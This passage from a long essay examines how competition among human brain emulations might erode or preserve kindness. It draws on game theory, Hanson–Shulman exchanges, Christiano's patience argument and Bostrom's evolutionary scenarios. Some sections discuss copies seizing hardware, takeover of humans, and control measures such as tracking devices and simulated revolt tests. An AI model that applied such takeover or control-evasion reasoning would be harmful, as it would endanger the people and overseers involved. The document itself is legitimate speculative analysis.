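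*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) builds on a result that William Press and Freeman Dyson published the year before. They showed that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortioner can use this to score, for example, three times as much as its partner. In the favor game, it returns each favor with 60 percent probability and never does one after a refusal. A partner who always cooperates then averages 0.8 per round, while the extortioner averages 2.4. Refusing every time would get the partner nothing, so a partner who cares only about its own score cooperates.

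Extortion does much worse in an evolving population. When two extortioners meet, both get nothing, so extortioners score lower as they become more common. Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy the strategies of higher scorers. Populations that began with extortion evolved toward strategies they called generous. A generous player cooperates with cooperators and punishes refusals only mildly, so it loses more than its partner does when cooperation fails.

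Too much generosity also fails. For a strategy of Press and Dyson's type to resist every rival in a population of 100, the partner must lose at least 0.51 for every 1 the generous player loses. In simulations that allowed any strategy based on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times longer near these resistant strategies than expected by chance.

These results assume that pairs play indefinitely, that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and that the population is not tiny. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, also found that extortion fails in large populations, but it remained competitive in populations of up to about ten. In a group that small, a player can get ahead by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own. When two separate populations played each other and one adapted more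 slowly, the slower population learned to extort the faster one. It took more than 90 percent of the gains on average under the settings the researchers chose.

An upload society might meet these exceptions. The relevant population may be the lineages that set their own policy rather than the individual copies, so ten lineages with a billion members each could behave like a population of ten. A lineage that restarted its negotiators from the same saved state every morning would also be very slow to adapt, and nobody could wear it down. Hilbe and colleagues mention strategies that extort only players who lack a shared tag. Copies that recognized one another could use such a strategy to spare their own lineage, which would remove the main reason extortion fails when it becomes common.

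Experiments with people have given conflicting results. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), participants played with either an extortioner or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous partners, because people refused to cooperate fully even though refusing cost them money. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), people gradually gave in, and the extortionate computer players earned significantly more than the generous ones. Half of the extortionate players earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

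The difference may be partly due to what players gain by winning. Extortion is harder to punish when beating the other player brings a bonus, as the title of *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* indicates. A crowded upload economy would offer such a bonus, because a lineage that out-earns its rivals can outbid them for the machines they run on. But no single model of repeated dealings can show whether extortion is the better strategy in general. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all the settings they tried.

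Selection for cheap workers could make extortion easier. People who punish extortion refuse unfair offers even when accepting would leave them better off than no deal. Flora's copies spread because they accept terms that Dora and Emil refuse. A market that favors workers who accept any offer above their upkeep would also fill the world with people who give in to extortion.

### Productive people and powerful people

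If employers copy whoever does the most useful work, they may not choose ruthless people. Hanson expects uploads to have the traits that make people more productive, so he predicts they will be smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable, emotionally stable, married, religious and early risers. Conscientiousness and agreeableness are close to the opposite of ruthlessness, since conscientious people tend to meet their obligations and agreeable people tend to be kind.

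However, Hanson also expects uploads to behave like people who gain and keep power today. They would promote themselves more, ask directly for what they want, flatter their bosses and seldom criticize them. An upload could therefore win copies by means other than good work, even without robbery.

Suppose two uploads, Nora and Oscar, each manage a team of programmers. Nora's team produces work worth 110, and she reports that accurately. Oscar's team produces work worth 100, but he persuades the owner that it is worth 120. The owner will copy Oscar if she relies on the managers' reports, but Nora if she runs both on the same task and measures the results. Employers could run such tests easily with uploads, but mostly for work with a clear result. Negotiators and heads of large organizations take longer to judge, and their results depend on what everyone else does. Uploads in those jobs would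 also have the most influence over who else gets copied.

As with the lender who selected for drive, even a weak correlation between the selected trait and character could matter. If kind people tended to be slightly more productive but slightly worse at gaining power, copying the most productive person would tend to spread kindness, while copying the person best at gaining power would tend to reduce it.

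Hanson's list also describes people whose colleagues, customers and courts punish cheating. Conscientiousness is an advantage partly because of those punishments, so agreeable and conscientious uploads might lose their advantage where nobody could enforce a contract.

### Stealing minds

Stealing a snapshot of an upload could yield more than stealing a machine, because the snapshot can be copied. Hanson warned in 1994 that a thief could have millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". Shulman thought the incentive for such piracy would be unprecedented, because upload labor would make up a much larger share of business costs than any software does today.

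Like slave owners, pirates would gain most from able people who refuse the going wage, so they would rather steal Dora than Flora. They would also avoid the cost of training, which an honest lineage has to recover from its copies' wages.

Mind theft would therefore multiply the victims much faster than the thieves. One ruthless upload might hold a million honest captives, so almost everyone in that population would have kind values but no power to act on them. Theft could also spread the lineage of someone who never agreed to be copied, such as Boris, the lawyer who works every waking hour.

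Uploads would have strong reasons to guard themselves. Hanson suggested that they might prefer physical bodies with skulls that would destroy their contents if anyone broke in, and that they might refuse to travel as data without strong encryption. In *The Age of Em*, he adds that most uploads would fear theft, partly because it could expose their secrets and waste what others had invested in them, though a few would let anyone copy them.

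Pirates would also have to sell what their captives produced. If clients insisted on knowing which copy did the work and who had authorized it, pirated copies of lawyers would struggle to find customers. A buyer of finished code might not ask. Theft would therefore pay best where the product couldn't be traced to the worker, or where a government ran the stolen copies and protected the buyers.

### Copies facing eviction

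Uploads with no ruthless tendencies might also seize property to stay alive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange in which Shulman raised this problem. He imagined that Google's servers held millions of copies of Alice, a specialist in one programming language. A new language then replaced hers, and copies of Bob offered to do the work for less. The Alices knew that Google would soon evict them. Shulman called this "the genocide of a tightly knit group of millions" and asked whether they would comply.

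The Alices would have potential allies, because most other uploads could expect the same fate when their own skills became obsolete. Shulman argued that the ability to use force depends more on numbers, skills and access to weapons than on legal ownership. Workers who had all three but no capital would probably take the owners' property unless something reliably kept them obedient. He added that if owners had such control, someone could use it to bring the whole world under one power.

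Hanson replied that people with ordinary personalities have accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive when they lived in poor cultures that supported these things. Most of those cultures were not totalitarian. Lenders would also see the danger coming, and he listed several ways to reduce it:

- fit rented bodies with devices that can track and disable them
- introduce better workers gradually, so that rebels have no obvious date on which to act
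- keep copies that will become obsolete together on hardware in different places
- train each lineage for several trades, so that it survives the loss of one
- choose uploads with no history of revolt, including in simulated tests
- let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and carry out the evictions.

Hanson also suggested that lenders might have to guarantee a retirement at slow speed. Running a million Alices at a thousandth of their working speed would cost 10,000 a month instead of 10 million. But he expected societies that rarely faced revolts even without such guarantees to have a competitive advantage.

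Shulman answered that these methods might well work, but that they confirmed his point about control. Hanson thought that repossessing bodies, as lenders now repossess cars, and checking workers' records fell far short of what a world dictatorship would need.

Each was right about some of the methods. Retirement and training for several trades give the Alices less reason to revolt and wouldn't help a dictator, but tracking devices and simulated revolts would, because they identify and stop people who would resist. Competition may still favor these controls, because an owner would pay for a simulated revolt once, however many copies followed, while retirement costs continue every month. The cheapest way to keep workers from stealing could therefore leave them unable to resist theft by whoever controlled them.

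### War when losses are replaceable

Shulman used a hypothetical war between two powers to show how aggression could benefit a side that is indifferent to its losses. Both powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. A 90 percent chance of death should deter people who care about their own survival. Shulman argued that for a power made up of superorganisms, such losses would be no worse than the daily deletion and replacement of copies.

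A population cut to a tenth of its size must double about 3.3 times to recover. If it doubles once a month, as the economy does in Hanson's forecast, that takes less than four months. The attacker would then have no rival. In the hawk-dove game, this corresponds to a very large prize and an injury that heals quickly.

But retaliation would also destroy machines, and an attacker cannot run its copies without them. Shulman assumed that the winner would rebuild with the spoils of war, but a strike that completely destroyed the enemy might leave few. Hanson observes in *The Age of Em* that uploads need not fear death but would still fear the destruction of war. A superorganism that wanted as many lasting copies as possible would consider destroyed factories a serious loss, even if it did not mourn the copies that died.

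The two powers may also differ less than Shulman's example suggests. Self-interested uploads could keep backups far from the fighting and regard a later restart as survival. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, whatever they think of their lineage. He added that we can infer little from this about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Shulman's aggressor therefore benefits most when its enemy lacks safe backups, its own factories survive, and it believes the enemy may strike first.

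Hanson expects uploads' poverty to make war more likely and their greater subjective age to make it less likely. He also expects their huge cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones.

### Whether integration would keep the peace

In 1994 Hanson considered what would happen if uploads decided to take everything by force, and compared this to asking whether short people might revolt tonight and kill all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could seize power if they coordinated, but such revolts are rare. Short people have tall friends, and they know that if they killed the tall people, blond people might be killed next. Violence is more common between neighboring nations, separate ethnic groups, and slaves and their owners.

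He concluded that uploads should live and work among ordinary people, and that both should lend and trade through the same institutions. Banishing uploads to space or the sea, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily might make conflict more likely.

This argument works well among uploads who belong to many overlapping groups. A programmer might share a lineage with one set of people, an employer with another and a neighborhood with a third. If her lineage robbed outsiders, her colleagues and neighbors would be among the victims. The argument is weaker if the same people make up an upload's lineage, workplace and neighborhood. Hanson expects the members of many teams to start and end together and to socialize mostly with each other. He also expects uploads to trust their lineages more than people trust their families.

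Even if the law treated uploads and humans equally, the difference in speed would separate them socially. To an upload running at a thousand times human speed, a one-minute remark by a human would last almost 17 hours. *The Age of Em* describes humans living comfortably on their investments at the margins of upload society. These humans would own a lot that uploads could steal, and would have few close friends among those uploads.

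Shared property law might still protect humans. A working upload expects to retire to a slow speed, and would then depend on the same protections as humans. Fast uploads that robbed humans could later rob retired uploads too. This gives workers a selfish reason to defend humans' property, as long as they expect to reach retirement and the law treats slow uploads and humans alike. Spurs, which are copies that stop at the end of the working day, would not have that reason.

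Hanson does not regard the danger as negligible. In a 2016 Econlib post about his public debate with Hanson, Caplan reported that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant "at most" 30 percent and was not sure what he had actually said. Even one year is a long time for uploads, because those running at Hanson's typical speed would experience it as a thousand years. He expects the entire upload era to last only a year or two.

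### How many predators an upload economy could support

Workers' spare income limits how many robbers a population can support. A robber who wants to live as well as Flora must take 12 a month, but each worker like Flora has only 2 left after paying for hardware, so the robber needs at least six victims even if every robbery succeeds and costs nothing. Even then, robbers could make up at most one-seventh of the population. If they stole more, workers could not pay for their machines and would shut down.

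The limit disappears if predators seize the machines, because they can then replace the workers with copies of themselves. But those copies would have to work or find someone else to rob. Lineages that spread by conquest might therefore end up with members who work as hard as Flora and remain ready to attack outsiders. Competition would favor both traits if work supported the lineage and conquest gave it machines to run more copies.

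Industrious lineages that lack this readiness do better where attackers lose things that backups cannot replace, where clients can trace each copy to its lineage, and where many lineages compete under laws that apply even to the strongest. Ruthless lineages do better where copies can act anonymously, where a few large lineages set the terms, or where evicted workers have nothing left to lose. The protections must also hold continuously, because a lineage that seized most of the hardware during one lapse could refuse to sell any to its rivals, who could not win it back by working harder.

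## Whether kind lineages can keep pace

Even if the law prevents robbery, so that lineages can gain hardware only by earning it, a lineage that shares its earnings will have less to invest than one that keeps everything. If that difference compounds for long enough, competition could remove kindness from the population without violence.

### What giving costs

Hana's lineage owns 99 percent of all wealth and spends part of its returns on leisure and on helping outsiders. Ivo's lineage owns the other 1 percent, reinvests everything and doubles its wealth every month. Fitness here means growth in wealth. If Ivo's wealth grows at a rate *g*, and Hana's lineage spends a fraction *s* of its returns, then its wealth grows at (1 − *s*)*g*. As in the earlier model of two types, the log odds shift toward Ivo by *sg* a month, and the lineages draw level after

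*t* = ln 99 ÷ (*sg*).

With monthly doubling, *t* is about 6.6/*s* months.

| Share of returns spent | Hana's share after two years | Months until her share falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.8% | 663 |
| 5% | 97.7% | 133 |
| 20% | 78% | 33 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 13 |

If Hana's lineage gives away 5 percent of its returns, it loses its majority after 11 years. But Ivo's wealth would have to double 133 times first, which would turn one gram of hardware into the mass of five million suns. Growth would slow long before that, and the year or two that Hanson allows for the upload era would be over. A lineage can therefore give modestly and keep its majority through a short race, but one that gives away half of its returns loses it in little more than a year.

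Some of the spending could also raise the lineage's returns enough to offset it. If rest and goodwill raised returns by 5.3 percent, the lineage could spend 5 percent of the higher total and still keep pace with Ivo.

### Giving later

Hana's lineage could instead reinvest everything now and be generous later. Its share would stay at 99 percent, and it would have more to give. After two years, each unit of its original wealth would have grown to 16.8 million units. If it had spent 5 percent of its returns all along, it would have 7.3 million units left and would have given away about 0.4 million.

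Uploads could postpone some kinds of help that humans have to give right away. If an upload loses its machine, a kind lineage can store its saved state cheaply and restart it years later. But if a thief is torturing an upload, it needs help now, because a later rescue would not undo the pain.

In 2013 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the case for patience to argue that the future would probably be good. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford 2024) breaks the argument into three premises: the people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it; their values, taken together, are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, in his judgment; and a future shaped by people with such values will be good.

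The first premise relies on the fact that very different aims require the same early steps. Someone who wants a world full of happy strangers and someone who wants a world full of copies of himself must both survive, save and acquire hardware. Selection acts on what they do, so it cannot favor one over the other while both are still saving. It favors both over people who would rather enjoy their wealth today. Christiano writes, "What natural selection selects for is patience."

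Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, examines Christiano's closely related "strategy-stealing assumption". Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can adopt whatever strategy works for their rivals and differ only in how they use what they gain.

If this is right, competition preserves the mix of values among patient founders. The share of kind founders grows only if they are more patient than others. Suppose 10 percent of founders are kind, and half of the kind founders are patient, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Selection for patience would then raise the kind share from 10 percent to about 36 percent.

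*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought's essay series on how good the long-term future could be, gives a reason to expect such a link. People who care impartially about others have more reason to save, since others will still need help in the future. But people with a misguided ideology can also be patient, and so can selfish people who care as much about their own distant future as about tomorrow. And the important decisions may come too early for patience to make much difference.

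### Whether the giving ever starts

The case for waiting doesn't weaken with time. If wealth doubles every month, waiting from month 24 to month 25 doubles the eventual gift, just as waiting through the first month did. Human donors can only wait until they die, but an upload can keep postponing the gift.

Great wealth may not make people give sooner. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away around $50 billion, or 6 percent of that. Some of them may be waiting for a better moment, and the figure doesn't show how many will never give. Rich people may also keep finding selfish uses for money, rather than running out and leaving more for others as economists might expect. The essay points out that someone might value 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. Ada, the lawyer who loves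 her copies' company, could easily spend a fortune on more of them.

A kind lineage could safely start giving once rivals could no longer take what it had. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how this might happen if defending resources became much easier than attacking them, particularly between distant star systems. Whoever held resources at that point could keep them indefinitely. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defense has the advantage in space at about 80 percent, but acknowledged that the most efficient structures there might be easy targets. Uploads in neighboring data centers would not have distance to protect them, so they could stop competing only if the law secured their property. Even then, they would need to earn enough to replace worn-out machines.

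The lineage's members would also have to keep their values while they saved. At a thousand times human speed, two years of saving would last 2,000 subjective years. If 1 percent of the remaining members gave up the plan each subjective decade, only 13 percent would still follow it at the end. The lineage would probably promote the members who were best at making money, and some of them would come to love growth for its own sake. Carlsmith describes a general pressure in this direction, because treating a useful means as an end can be a competitive advantage.

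Saved states offer some protection. The lineage could store a snapshot of Hana from before the race and let fresh copies of her decide how to spend the money. Forethought suggests a similar check for institutions run by AI, in which people reload the original system to see whether later versions have strayed from its goals. But a newly started Hana would know only what the managers told her about the past 2,000 subjective years, and they could refuse to start her at all. A lineage that doesn't mind what its successors value doesn't have to spend anything on these precautions.

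### Patient fanatics and hesitant founders

Crawford doubts that the people who care most about the future have mostly good values, because fanatics care about the distant future too. In one of his models, kind people who plan for the long term start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, compared with 1 for people who care only about the short term. Fanatics start at 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8. The kind group peaks at just over 20 percent of the population, when fanatics already make up about half, and then shrinks as the fanatics keep spreading.

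The rates are illustrative, and Crawford thinks it implausible that any fanatical group would stay ahead permanently. In another of his examples, kind people spread steadily at a rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at 2 and spread at 0.8 the rest of the time. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the kind people, but the kind people come to outnumber the fanatics because each fanatical group averages only 0.92. A lineage that grows in bursts and then collapses is therefore less dangerous than its growth during those bursts would suggest.

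Crawford argues against the premise that those who care most about the future will have the most influence over it. In Crawford's view, careful people hesitate to do anything drastic or irreversible because they know how much is at stake, how little they can predict and how wrong their own values might be. People with short-term aims may do such things without thinking about the consequences.

A lineage that paused to deliberate would quickly lose ground in an upload economy. If Hana's lineage stopped growing for six months while it decided whether copying was right, its share would fall from 99 to 61 percent. If it instead gave away 5 percent of its returns, the same decline would take ten years. However, uploads running at a thousand times human speed could do six subjective months of thinking in less than five hours. They would lose ground mainly when they had to wait for something slower,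 such as human consent or the results of a physical experiment.

Crawford also doubts the premise that kind people would produce a good future once they had the power, because they might lock in values they would have rejected after more thought. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain how good the future will be. His argument undermines the inference from patience to kindness, but it does not show that kindness tends to lose.

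### Gifts that never come back

Hanson is more pessimistic about people who help others at a cost to their own lineage. In *On Evolved Values*, he considers someone who builds a useful bridge or invents something for the good of civilization. If this reduces the long-term reproduction of whatever led to the good deed, such as the person's genes and culture, deeds like it will become rarer. Hanson asks whether civilization is better off with more of them today and fewer later.

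Hanson warns against counting it as success when outsiders imitate a generous lineage. He imagines people who make the color purple more popular. If they reproduce less than their rivals, purple will eventually decline along with them. Similarly, Hana's lineage might popularize charity while losing the wealth that let it promote charity.

Hanson and Christiano disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hanson holds that selection favors minds that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. A patient altruist who is still saving also behaves this way, so Hanson's objection applies mainly once the altruist starts giving. But Hanson also expects minds that want descendants directly to have an advantage in changing conditions, because a simple goal makes the best action easier to find. Ivo's copies have fewer steps to get wrong than Hana's, who must keep working out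 why growth today will help strangers later and could be led astray by a clever argument or a tempting cause.

Hanson sees no escape except stopping evolution, which would take a strong government over the whole civilization. He thinks this would risk slow decay and isn't worth it. In a later addition to the post, he allowed that the strategy that maximizes reproduction might also serve other values under some conditions, though these could be hard to maintain.

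### Promises that cannot wait

A lineage can postpone its gifts, but it must refuse to lie, steal or exploit while it is still competing with rivals that do. Suppose exploiting captive workers raises a lineage's growth rate by 20 percent. A lineage that refuses to exploit them falls behind as fast as one that gives away a sixth of its returns. If the exploiter's wealth doubles every month, the other lineage's share of their combined wealth drops from 99 to 86 percent in two years, and its restraint adds nothing to its savings.

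Carlsmith lists such rules among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption can fail. A kind lineage could adopt exploitation, but it would then cause the very harm it wanted to prevent. Carlsmith also mentions the burden of protecting vulnerable people, such as biological humans. He argues that the record of free societies outperforming tyrannies doesn't settle whether exploitation pays, because about a century of success is little evidence about the full range of possible political strategies.

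Caring about others also gives blackmailers something to threaten. Suppose Clara, the thieving lawyer, steals a saved state of Dora and threatens to torture a thousand copies of her unless someone pays. Clara has no reason to approach Ivo's lineage, which doesn't care about the copies, but Hana's lineage would have to choose between paying and letting them suffer. Saving its generosity for later would not help, because the threat works as soon as Clara knows what the lineage values.

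Forethought warns that people with the right values could lose most of their resources to blackmail even if nobody carried out a threat, partly because they would be less willing to make threats themselves. A firm policy of never giving in would discourage blackmailers if they believed it, but they might still test it, and their victims would suffer.

Kindness offers no obvious advantage in an open fight either. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, sees no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. How much these commitments disadvantage a kind lineage therefore depends heavily on whether someone else prevents theft, slavery and extortion. Where the law reliably prevents these crimes, refusing to commit them is almost no disadvantage.

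### Kindness that is cheap or pays

A lineage could be kind with little extra hardware by promising to retire each spur after its one day of work, instead of deleting it, and then running it slowly. At a thousand times human speed, a machine gets through about 30,000 such days a month. If the economy doubles monthly, there would be about 43,000 retired spurs for every working one. Running them all at human speed would take 43 times as much hardware as the workers use, but running them at a thousandth of human speed would take only about 4 percent as much, plus storage.

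The promise would become harder to keep if growth stopped. Each month, the growing number of retired spurs would need additional hardware equal to 3 percent of what the workers use. The lineage could avoid most of this expense by storing new retirees without running them. A promise to support any upload in need would be more dangerous, because other lineages could make penniless copies to claim the money.

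Trade can also make kindness cheap. Forethought argues that even a minority who care about digital minds could do a lot for them if the majority were merely indifferent. For example, if an employer could give its spurs a pleasant last hour for a tenth of a percent of their running cost but had no interest in doing so, a kind lineage could pay for it.

Trade works less well when both sides want unlimited amounts of the same thing. If Ivo wants as many lasting copies as possible, every machine that Hana uses for leisure means one fewer copy for him. They could still agree to keep workers happy, as long as happiness didn't reduce output, because the same upload would satisfy them both. They could also agree to avoid an arms race, since Ivo wants the machines to last. Carlsmith's hardest case is a "locust-like" rival, which only wants to grow and consume as fast as possible. It has no reason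 to accept limits on waste, because it values the consumption itself. Few if any human founders would have this aim, so among uploads the danger would come mainly from editing or from their values drifting over a long time.

Other kinds of kindness have practical benefits. Rest can improve work, and honest dealing attracts partners where reputations last. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk on AI futures, argues that competition itself produced much of human kindness, because groups that cooperated could defeat individuals who did not. Anger and envy also helped by leading people to punish cheats and resist anyone who became too powerful. According to the talk, similar values should emerge among other minds if they have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated, and can gain from trade.

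It also describes how greater intelligence might undo this. Rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are shortcuts for minds that can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. A mind that could work this out would no longer need the rule. Uploads would begin with human limits, but a lineage could have a thousand copies spend a subjective year planning a single negotiation. Simple honesty might then survive in everyday dealings but not in the largest ones, where that much planning would be worthwhile.

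A commenter on the version posted as *When does competition lead to recognisable values* objected that a capable mind can cooperate for strategic reasons without valuing friendship, and that this is not real friendship. The objection has less force for uploads than for minds built from scratch, because human founders would bring real affection with them and competition would not have to create it. Affectionate lineages would lose ground to purely strategic ones only if their affection led them to make worse bargains, for example by staying loyal to a partner who had stopped being useful.

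## What selection could remove from upload life

Helping others is one way an upload could spend time without earning anything. People also play games, argue about philosophy, listen to music and sit around with friends, and an upload would need hardware time to do these things. In a competitive economy, an hour of music that doesn't improve an upload's work costs its lineage as much as giving an hour's pay to strangers. In 2004 Bostrom described two ways selection against such uses of time could end badly. He wanted to weaken the belief that because evolution produced us, it will keep producing better forms of life.

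### Work without enjoyment

In the scenario Bostrom called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", uploads stay conscious but stop doing almost everything that people now do for its own sake. Humans evolved a taste for humor, love, games, art and friendship in conditions where these helped them reproduce. The same tastes might not help an upload. The fittest way of life might be intense, repetitive work without a break, perhaps aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

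Today's leisure tells us little about what competition would allow in the long run, even though people have competed for thousands of years and now have more free time than their ancestors. Bostrom argued that human desires do not fit present conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men want offspring in that abstract way. Economies have outgrown populations partly for this reason, and fast copying would reverse that. Even if uploads settled space in every direction at the speed of light, resources would not keep up for long, because those within reach would grow only as a power of time, while the population could grow exponentially.

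This scenario goes much further than Hanson's forecast, in which uploads work perhaps 12 hours a day and keep any rest that raises their output enough to make up for the lost time. Hanson also describes an era that lasts a year or two, while Bostrom asked where selection would eventually lead. Selecting among human founders could not fully produce Bostrom's scenario, because every founder needs rest and gets bored. Someone would have to edit minds or build workers out of parts of them.

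### Minds taken apart

Bostrom's other scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", starts with uploads making many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard are more profitable because they work together more easily, so standards spread. Instead of using their own abilities, uploads begin to rent modules, first to do arithmetic for their accounts, then to handle language, and finally an "executive module" that reads their goals and runs their lives. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, and they gradually lose out to more efficient rivals.

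A small saving could be enough to drive this. Flora, the cheapest contract lawyer, pays 10 a month for hardware. Suppose a tenth of that goes to her arithmetic, which she uses 1 percent of the time. A shared module would cost her about 0.01 a month instead of 1. A rival who rents arithmetic and wants the same 2 a month for herself can then work for about 11, while Flora needs 12. Renting arithmetic seems harmless, and each later step might seem harmless too.

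The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom pointed out that we value corporations and states only for what they do for people, and that nobody mourns deleted code. A world made up only of such things, some larger than a human mind and some smaller, would have wealth but "nobody there to benefit". He saw no moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, so he objected to losing consciousness, not biology.

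The scenario depends on whether minds can be divided into parts that work separately. Bostrom allowed that a math module might have to fit a particular language module, and both a particular executive module, so that the most efficient unit would be about the size of a whole human mind. He saw no strong reason to expect this, since human minds may be the best design only for human brains, which can't copy their parts or exchange signals quickly. But Hanson's doubt about superorganisms counts against the scenario, because if values, skills and beliefs are mixed up in the brain, it will be hard to rent out one without the others. There is also no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody could say whether it would disappear, or at which step.

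Outsourcing need not be a disaster if somebody remains to own the modules. In *Moloch*, a 2014 post, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute imagined workers assembled from copied pieces of uploads. Making them would destroy no one, and they would clearly not be conscious. Humans and ordinary uploads would own them, which would be no worse than running an economy on machines. The danger in Bostrom's version is that owners who keep their minds whole would be less efficient than those who do not.

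### Dying out and falling behind

Bostrom used the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that stay conscious and pursue things such as play, love and art for their own sake. Competitors could take these agents' resources until the agents die out, or outgrow them, leaving them with an ever smaller share of the population and its wealth.

Bostrom counted the second outcome as a disaster too, because the survivors would miss out on resources they could otherwise have acquired. Suppose eudaemonic uploads own 100 machines and would have acquired another 900, but faster competitors get those 900 first. Nobody has died or lost any property, but nine-tenths of the good lives that could have existed never will.

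However, eudaemonic uploads can gain resources even as their share falls. If the competitors' industry raised the total to a million machines and the eudaemonic uploads ended up with 0.2 percent of them, they would have 2,000, twice what they could have acquired alone. Bostrom accepted this. He wanted to maximize eudaemonic agents' total resources and thought that other kinds of agent could be useful if they increased what there was to share. His argument is therefore strongest for things that industry cannot increase, such as stars.

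He also doubted that eudaemonic agents could protect their property from much richer rivals forever. Ecologists expect the less efficient of two species in the same niche to die out. But uploads could form alliances, and might even be able to prove that they had permanently committed to one side. Some eudaemonic agents might then join the winners in a war and be safe afterward. Others might survive only by suppressing the tastes that made them eudaemonic.

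### Whether art would survive as a signal

People danced and joked long before they were rich, and these behaviors survived natural selection even though they seem useless. One explanation is that they are costly signals, which reveal hidden qualities because they are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a huge tail, and a quick wit may reveal a good brain. If uploads needed such signals, competition would preserve some play and art.

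Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that costly signals would survive among uploads. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Uploads might also be able to prove their qualities in ways that use fewer resources. Professional lenders already rely on bank statements more than on designer suits, and an auditor could inspect an upload's mind directly. Even if costly signals survived, they might not be worth having. Rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, held ceremonies in which they destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

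The point about auditing is especially strong for uploads. An employer who can run a copy of a candidate for a day doesn't need to judge her by her conversation. Signals might last longer in friendship and politics, where people want to know how someone will treat them over many years and a short test reveals less.

### What copying stripped from a virus and a program

There is experimental evidence that selection for fast copying removes whatever isn't needed for copying. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put the genetic material, RNA, of a virus that infects bacteria in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube, then repeated this 74 times. They gradually cut the interval to five minutes, which favored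 the molecules that finished copying first.

In the tube, the RNA did not need the instructions that the virus uses inside a cell to build its coat and help make the enzyme. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer infect bacteria. By the 74th, it had lost 83 percent of its length. The short version produced RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and since each molecule was 17 percent as long, new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast. The short version still had the sequence that the enzyme recognizes. Random fragments of the original, which may lack that sequence, could not complete copying.

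The biologist Thomas Ray found something similar in a computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a system in which small programs copy themselves within a limited memory. Random errors alter the programs, and when the memory is 80 percent full, the system starts deleting them, mostly the oldest and most faulty first. Ray wrote the first program, 80 instructions long. A single error could make it treat the start of its copying routine as its own end. It then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the routine.

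These offspring could not copy themselves alone, but they could run the copying routine of a nearby program. These parasites were shorter than their hosts, so they multiplied faster. When hosts became scarce, most parasites failed to find a routine and died off, and the hosts recovered. Resistant hosts later appeared, then parasites that got around the resistance, and programs that caused parasites to copy them instead. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the first program.

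Selection shortened programs when length was a disadvantage, but when Ray gave larger programs enough extra processing time, they grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. When size made no difference to processing time, programs stayed near their original length for long periods and then suddenly evolved to between 400 and 800 instructions.

### What carries over to minds that plan

Both experiments support part of Bostrom's argument. A trait that costs time and brings no advantage tends to disappear, and even an essential ability can disappear from a type that can use another type's. Ray's parasites closely resemble an upload that rents its arithmetic. They also show a limit, since some other type must keep the ability, although a provider of arithmetic need not be conscious.

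The virus and the programs lost parts through copying errors, but an upload's copies would be exact, so a love of music would disappear only if someone edited it out, if it faded with experience, or if founders without it multiplied faster. Exact copying would also preserve any trait that did not slow multiplication. In the test tube, almost nothing met that condition, because every extra piece of RNA took time to copy.

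Planning could speed up the losses. Tomasik (2013) observed in *The Future of Darwinism* that intelligence lets people run a competition in their heads and try out only the winner. Sometimes they can skip the competition, as when they use calculus instead of trial and error to find the highest point of a curve. An upload that knew which of its tastes cost money could remove them all in one edit, without waiting for 74 rounds of selection.

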